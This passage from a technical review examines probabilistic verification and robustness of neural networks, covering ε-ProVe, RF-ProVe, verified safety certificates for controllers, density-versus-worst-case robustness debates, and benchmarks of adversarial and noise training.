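ε-ProVe makes this claim for all its boxes together, so it needs more points per box. About 3,220 are enough for 10,000 boxes, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. Their proof counts only the boxes in the final lists, although the program could wrongly accept any impure box it tests, including boxes that it later cuts. The correction should therefore count every test. With 3,500 points per box, 99.9% confidence would still hold for about 41,000 tests, and the running times suggest that most of the reported runs stayed within that number.

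For a two-input network that is safe on 79.1% of its input region, ε-ProVe listed 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the region in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took nearly four hours. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 61 seconds to list safe boxes covering 64.7% of the region, while sampling estimated that 67.6% was safe. An exact check of all 252 boxes for another two-input network found failures in two boxes, covering less than 0.05% of each of those two boxes.

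These lists are less suitable for blocking failures. For ACAS Xu 2.1, the safe boxes cover 97.47% of the region, and random testing estimates that 99.25% of it is safe. A monitor that admitted only inputs from these boxes would block 2.53% of inputs, and at least about 70% of those would be safe. Rare failures can also go unnoticed. A network that fails on one input in 10,000 would pass the first 3,500 tests 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then list the whole region, including the failing inputs, as one safe box.

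ε-ProVe also has a coverage theorem, but it doesn't apply to these experiments, so the high coverage they measured isn't guaranteed. The theorem requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than 0.5% of the input region when R = 0.995. The experiments allowed 18 successive cuts, and halving a region 18 times leaves boxes that each fill about 0.0004% of it.

### Fewer boxes from a random forest

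ε-ProVe's repeated cutting can produce thousands of small boxes that are hard for a person to interpret. RF-ProVe, the method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, tries to find a few large ones. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to predict which of them satisfy the property. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and a leaf that contains only satisfying examples becomes a candidate.

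A leaf with few examples may look pure by chance. RF-ProVe therefore draws new points from the leaf's box and keeps the box only if they all satisfy the property. Boxes from different trees may overlap, so one tree can cover parts of the preimage that another missed.

The table compares the methods with a coverage target of 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two tasks, a balancing problem and a simulated moon landing.

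| Task | Method | Boxes or polytopes | Coverage | Impurity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
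| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's advantage is clearest on Dubinsrejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target and used the fewest pieces. The paper describes every method's output as boxes, but PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted sides, so the piece counts are not fully comparable. A box is also easier to read because it gives a separate range for each input.

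Skipping the step that draws new points raised impurity from 0.3% to about 3.5% on both Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin, two of the harder tasks, and made the lists longer.

### One box or the whole list

RF-ProVe's stated confidence of 99.9% applies to each box separately, not to the whole list. It uses about 1,379 points per box however many boxes it tests. If it tested 1,024 candidates that all had a purity just below 99.5%, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one would be about 64%. Using 2,761 points per box would bring that below 0.1%, so a valid guarantee for all the boxes would need only about twice as many new points.

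RF-ProVe also skips the test on new points if a leaf already contains enough satisfying training examples. This invalidates the statistical argument, because the leaf's edges were fitted to exclude the failing examples. The leaf can therefore look purer than it is, and only a test on new points supports the claim.

Even if every box meets the standard, their union can be less pure if they overlap. In five dimensions, ten boxes could share the same pure core, each extending slightly past a different face of that core into impure space. If each box were 0.5% impure, their union would be nearly 5% impure.

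The measured impurity for the whole list was at most 0.3% on these four tasks, so these gaps did little visible harm in the experiments. This does not guarantee that impurity will be as low for other networks.

### Training safety certificates for controllers

Imperfect boxes do less harm if they only guide training and a verifier checks the result, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026).

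A safety certificate here is a second network, V, which assigns a number to each state of a controlled system. A car's state, for example, could be its position and heading. The states where V is at most 0 form the certified region. Every state in this region must be safe, and from each one the controller must keep the system in the region at the next step. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the region never leaves it.

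A newly trained V usually violates these conditions somewhere. The earlier method searches for violations with a gradient-based attack, retrains V on what it finds, and calls a verifier when the attack finds nothing more. An attack searches only near its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere. The verifier then has to find them, which takes much more computation.

Clement and colleagues instead use a method based on RF-ProVe to list boxes that cover most of the violations. They sample states from these boxes, check each state directly, and retrain V on the real violations. If a box also contains states that aren't violations, some samples are wasted, but they don't affect the retraining. The verifier can still find any violation the list misses, so the final proof does not depend on the statistical guarantees.

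The table gives averages over three runs. The certified share is the estimated share of truly safe starting states that the certified region includes.

| Task | State variables | Certified share, attack | Certified share, boxes | Time, attack | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer car | 4 | Timeout | 61.6% | Timeout | 1,729 s |
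| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The most convincing improvement in quality is on Robot Arm, where the certified region is 21 points larger, well above the variation between runs. The two methods certified nearly equal shares on Pendulum, Unicycle and Cart Pole. Clement and colleagues suggest that boxes fit Cart Pole's curved boundaries poorly.

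The averages make the time savings look more certain than they are. For Robot Arm, the reported mean and standard deviation are possible only if one run with the attack took more than five hours and the other two averaged about 35 minutes or less. The runs with boxes averaged 29 minutes, so one slow run accounts for most of the difference. That run would also exceed the stated time limit of 150 minutes. The fourfold saving on Cart Pole is more reliable because the times varied much less.

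A separate experiment replaced the boxes with uniform sampling over all states. For Robot Arm, uniform sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 training steps, while the method with boxes produced one in about 2,100. The benefit seems to come from concentrating samples where violations are, not just from searching more widely than an attack does.

Clement and colleagues also used the RoboRacer certificate to block unsafe actions. Before each action, a filter predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if that state would be outside the certified region. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. With the backup controller alone, the car crashed in four of the five runs.

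The proof behind the filter assumes that a network trained to imitate the car under the backup controller does so exactly, and that the free corridor has constant width. A real car and track will not match these assumptions perfectly, so the trials are separate evidence that the filter works. Five runs are too few to show that crashes are rare, since even with a crash rate of 45%, all five would be clean about one time in twenty.

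## What the share of failing inputs says about robustness

An attacker needs only one failing input, so a low density of failing inputs, such as one perturbed image in a billion, gives no protection if the attacker can find one. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection to their own tool, PROVERO, which tests the density against a threshold. They write that an adversary would exploit the weakest link, so the distance to the nearest failing input is perhaps the only quantity that matters.

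A low density stops an attacker who can only guess, since at a density of 10⁻⁹ random guessing takes a billion attempts on average. But an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the gradient, the direction of change in the input that harms the decision most, and follow it. Wang and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. When every value in an image could change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, uniform noise left 97% of a ResNet-18 network's correct decisions unchanged, while an attack that took only three steps along the gradient left 3%.

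Defenders of density as a measure reply that many systems face noise but no attacker. Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second and noise causes an error in one frame in a billion. One camera then fails about once every 13 months, and a fleet of 1,000 cameras fails about once every nine hours. An engineer can decide whether that rate is acceptable, but can't calculate it from the distance to the nearest failing input.

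They also argue that worst-case robustness lowers accuracy and is often unattainable. In one benchmark, training a ResNet-18 against attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.9% to 83.8%. Such training doesn't certify that the network is robust. Verifiers can, but they often run out of time on large networks.

Another argument for density is that it can rank networks that all fail somewhere. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, left at most 0.01% of correct decisions intact on each of Wang and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 networks, so it could not separate them. Under uniform noise, their robustness ranged from 93.4% to 97.2%. Someone who favors worst-case robustness can answer that a tie is the right result because all four networks are equally useless against this attacker. Smaller attacks can also break the tie. With a limit of 4 levels instead of 16, a ten-step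 attack left 35% of the ResNet-18's correct decisions intact.

Baluta and colleagues give one case in which density matters even for security. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, so the result depends on how many copies fail. Suppose the copies are uniformly distributed over a disc of radius 1. Network A fails at every point more than 0.6 from the centre, which is 64% of the disc. Network B fails only in a spot of radius 0.1 centred 0.3 from the disc's centre, which is 1% of the disc. The nearest failure is 0.6 from the centre for A and 0.2 for B, yet smoothing gives the right answer with B and the wrong one with A. The argument is sound, but it uses density to obtain a worst-case guarantee and does not show that density can replace one.

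The objection therefore holds against any claim that a low density of failing inputs makes a network secure. Density is still the right measure of failures caused by noise, as long as the tests use the kind of noise that will occur in use.

### A failing region one brightness level away

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose a network changes its decision whenever the sum of these values rises by at least 3,072. An attacker can cause this by raising every value by one brightness level, which nobody would notice.

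Independent uniform noise of up to 16 levels in either direction changes a typical value by about 9 levels, much more than the attack does, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The total change has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 16 × √(3,072/3) = 512 levels. The threshold is six standard deviations away, so the noise crosses it about one time in a billion. The failing region therefore fills about a billionth of the perturbation region, although its nearest point is only a sixteenth of the way to the edge. If the image had a single value and the decision changed at one level, the same noise would cause a failure 47% of the time.

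In high dimension, random tests also almost never try small perturbations. A cube 99% as wide as the perturbation region has 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume, so practically every random test changes at least one value by more than 99% of the permitted amount. A network could fail on nearly everything inside the smaller cube and still pass the test. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses the same kind of product to show that cubes around different images share almost no volume.

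The flat boundary in this example is fairly realistic. Burfitt and colleagues cite experiments in which the decision boundary near ordinary images was flat in almost all directions. When the boundary is flat, density is higher the nearer the boundary is, because noise crosses it more often. If the decision changed at half a level per value instead of one, the density would rise from one in a billion to about one in 740. Density can then rank images correctly by vulnerability, even though it is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary.

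### Density and the success of attacks

Baluta and colleagues tested this link on 38 image classifiers. For each image, they used PROVERO to find the "adversarial hardness", the largest perturbation size at which the tool still accepts that the density of failing inputs is below 0.1%. They compared it with the smallest perturbations at which two attacks, PGD and C&W, succeeded. PGD takes repeated gradient steps under a limit on the change to any single value, while C&W searches for the failing input closest to the original image in straight-line distance.

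Hardness and attack size were strongly correlated, with an average coefficient of 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. Images that needed more noise before failures became common usually also needed a larger attack. This is useful because PROVERO only needs to run the network, while both attacks need its gradients.

The correlation was weaker on the five large ImageNet networks, averaging 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W. It was weakest, at 0.39, for C&W on a digit classifier trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust. Baluta and colleagues report a significance level below 0.01 in every case, but with 25 images per network, a correlation of 0.39 has a p-value of about 0.06.

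The two sizes can be highly correlated without being similar. In the brightness example, one level is enough for an attack, but noise must reach about 31 levels before 0.1% of inputs fail. If every image had this same 31-to-1 ratio, the correlation would be perfect.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Their data do not support this, because they calculated each correlation across images within one network. Suppose noise becomes a problem at 30 levels for network A and 20 for network B, while attacks succeed at 1 level for A and 2 for B. Hardness would rank A as more robust, although B is harder to attack. The correlation across images could still be perfect within each network.

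### Training against attacks or on noise

Comparisons between differently trained networks show that this can happen. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. Six are forms of adversarial training, and others add random noise to the training images. CVaR draws several noisy copies and concentrates on those with the largest errors, while AT-PR searches for attacked images surrounded by the largest region of failures.

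They measured accuracy on ordinary images and under four attacks, robustness to random noise, training time, and the drop in performance from training images to test images. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a noise size of 0.03 is about 8 brightness levels and 0.12 is about 31.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness to noise of 0.03 | Robustness to noise of 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
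|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

Training on uniform noise removed more than half of the failures at a noise size of 0.03 but gave no protection against AutoAttack at that size. Training against attacks reduced the failures and improved resistance to AutoAttack. In NPAQ's counts for small binarized networks, however, adversarial training brought no consistent benefit.

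The CVaR result supports one of the arguments for density, that how robust a network appears depends on the attack used. The network kept 33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under C&W, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look partly robust.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share of images that keep the right label under at least 99% of perturbations of size 0.03. This share was 98.0% with PGD training, 94.9% with uniform noise and 89.8% with standard training. They conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at noise alone.

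That conclusion depends on which images they count. Their noise measures include only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, which is reasonable. But this makes the test easier for a less accurate network, because it excludes many of the difficult images. Multiplying ordinary accuracy by robustness gives the share of all cases in which the network is right both before and after the noise.

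| Training | Right before and after noise of 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD attacks | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD attacks | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

PRBench introduces KL-PGD, a variant in which the attack tries to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible. On this network and dataset, training on Gaussian noise beats both attack-based methods at noise sizes of 0.03 and 0.08, but KL-PGD leads at 0.12. A developer who expects mild noise and no attackers would do better with noise training, which also takes about a tenth of the time.

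The same issue affects the reported drop from training to test images. For noise of size 0.03, Zhang and colleagues give a drop of 11.4 percentage points for PGD training and 4.8 for uniform noise. PGD training has a test robustness of 99.6% on the main measure, so its drop on that measure could be at most 0.4 points. The reported drop must therefore include the misclassified images that the main measure leaves out. When those images are included, noise training carries over to new images better than PGD training.

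### Weighting down the worst attacks

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) directly targets robustness to noise. It starts with a lower bound on the probability that a noisy input keeps the right label. It writes the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving a simple argument about the training loss.

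The loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives the right label. An input can fail only if another label scores at least as high, so q is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a share s of noisy inputs fails, the average loss is therefore at least about 0.69·s. An average loss of 0.01 would guarantee that at most about 1.4% of noisy inputs fail.

To improve this bound, Zhang and colleagues train on attacks generated by a partly random search, giving less weight to those with the highest loss. They prove that, with many attacks per image and exact weights, this becomes equivalent to the more obvious method of training on noisy images.

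The practical version uses one attack per image and weights each attack by exp(−β × loss), with β = 0.001 as the example value. At that value, an attack with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an attack with zero loss. Because β is so small, the method is closer to ordinary adversarial training with a randomized attack than to the noise training in the theory.

The researchers compared it with six forms of adversarial training on two network architectures and two datasets. It had the highest robustness to noise at all four noise sizes for every combination of architecture and dataset. The table compares it with PGD training at the largest size, 0.2.

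| Dataset and network | Noise robustness, PGD training | Noise robustness, new method | Accuracy under PGD attack, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD attack, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 80.6% | 45.8% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 59.0% | 67.1% | 24.0% | 17.3% |

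In all four rows, the method that is more robust to noise is less accurate under attack. The loss in worst-case robustness is 13 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though Zhang and colleagues call it nominal.

The gain in noise robustness is also less certain than the new method's wins in every comparison suggest. At a noise size of 0.1, it leads the best alternative by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Removing the weights lowered robustness from 67.1% to 64.0% in one CIFAR-100 network and made almost no difference in the other. The main comparison also leaves out networks trained on plain noise, although the theory points to that method and the PRBench results suggest it would be a strong competitor.

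### Failing regions that are thin but widespread

Neither density nor nearest distance measures how much of the input space lies close to a failure. Suppose a network on the unit square fails in 100 evenly spaced vertical strips, each 0.00001 wide. The density is only 0.1%, but no input is more than about 0.005 from a failing one. If the strips merged into a single band of the same total width, most inputs would be far from it. The strips have 100 times as much boundary as the band.

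Burfitt and colleagues estimate the size of this boundary for trained networks. They draw random points from small cubes around the training images and run a one-step gradient attack from each point. The attack can change each value by at most 0.002 to 0.003. They use the share of points where the attack changes the network's decision to estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. This volume is roughly proportional to the boundary's area if the layer is thin enough. The estimate tends to be too low because a one-step attack can miss a nearby failure.

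They tested convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with ten networks per setting and 100,000 random points per measurement. They varied the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training, from 0 to 50%. In the convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. In one MNIST experiment, the boundary was smallest at 30% and accuracy was highest at about 40%.

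The fully connected networks had no such consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the boundary near the training images kept shrinking as dropout increased, even after accuracy had peaked. A smaller boundary may well make a network more robust, but Burfitt and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared boundary size only with accuracy on ordinary images, not with accuracy under attack.

### The choice of distribution

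Deployed systems rarely encounter uniform pixel noise, and a different kind of noise can change the share of failing inputs enormously. In the brightness example, independent noise of up to 16 levels causes a failure one time in a billion. A change in lighting instead shifts all the values together. If that shift is uniformly random, up to 16 levels in either direction, it exceeds one level and causes a failure 47% of the time. The network, the failing region and the limit on each value are the same in both cases.

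Tests on medical images show how much the kind of disturbance can matter. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They applied six kinds of realistic corruption, including blur and changes in colour or brightness. The ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the 7,180 uncorrupted test images correctly.

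| Corruption | ResNet-18 robustness | ResNet-50 robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Changed colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness, but they tested no attacks, so they have no direct comparison. The results show that a single robustness figure would hide a large weakness. Motion blur can change many pixels by far more than a few brightness levels, so a worst-case guarantee for small changes would not cover it. The worst-case approach still requires choosing a perturbation region, though not a distribution.

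Wang and colleagues search for the lowest robustness over a set of plausible distributions by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, whose centres, spreads and weights can depend on the image or its label. The mixture generates low-resolution noise, which the program enlarges to the size of the image, and the program limits how much each value can change. They then use gradients through the network to adjust the mixture so that it causes as many failures as possible. The table gives the lowest robustness they found for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven Gaussians.

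| Largest change per value | Uniform noise | Lowest value found | Ten-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 99.7% | 95.6% | 34.9% |
| 8 levels | 99.3% | 86.5% | 6.3% |
| 16 levels | 97.3% | 64.9% | 0.05% |

This search can also change which network looks more robust. With changes of up to 16 levels, the ResNet-18 scores higher than a ResNet-50 under uniform noise, 97.2% to 94.9%, but lower under the fitted distributions, 76.3% to 86.8%. The ResNet-50 also keeps more of its correct decisions under the three-step PGD attack, 5.8% to 3.1%, so this worst-case test again reverses the ranking by density under uniform noise.

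The size of the ResNet-50's lead depends on which network computes the image features used in the search. The researchers normally used the network under test. When they used the ResNet-18's features for both searches, the lead fell from 10.5 points to 3.9. With the ResNet-50's features for both, it fell to 0.4.

The reported values are also less conservative than intended. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the minimum, because noise that is the same for every image is still allowed. But in the experiment with changes of up to 16 levels, the lowest value found was 84.2% with image-dependent noise and 73.3% without it, so the search over image-dependent noise missed the true minimum by at least 10.9 points. The main comparison uses noise that depends on both image and label, which gave the 76.3% above, although noise that depended only on the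 label gave 64.9%.

The method also requires more access and computation than random testing. Each search takes 50 passes through the training data and needs the network's gradients, so it does not work on a black-box system. Even a perfect search would not predict how often a system fails in use, because the noise that produces the lowest robustness may never occur in a real sensor. An engineer who needs a failure rate still has to measure the disturbances the system encounters.
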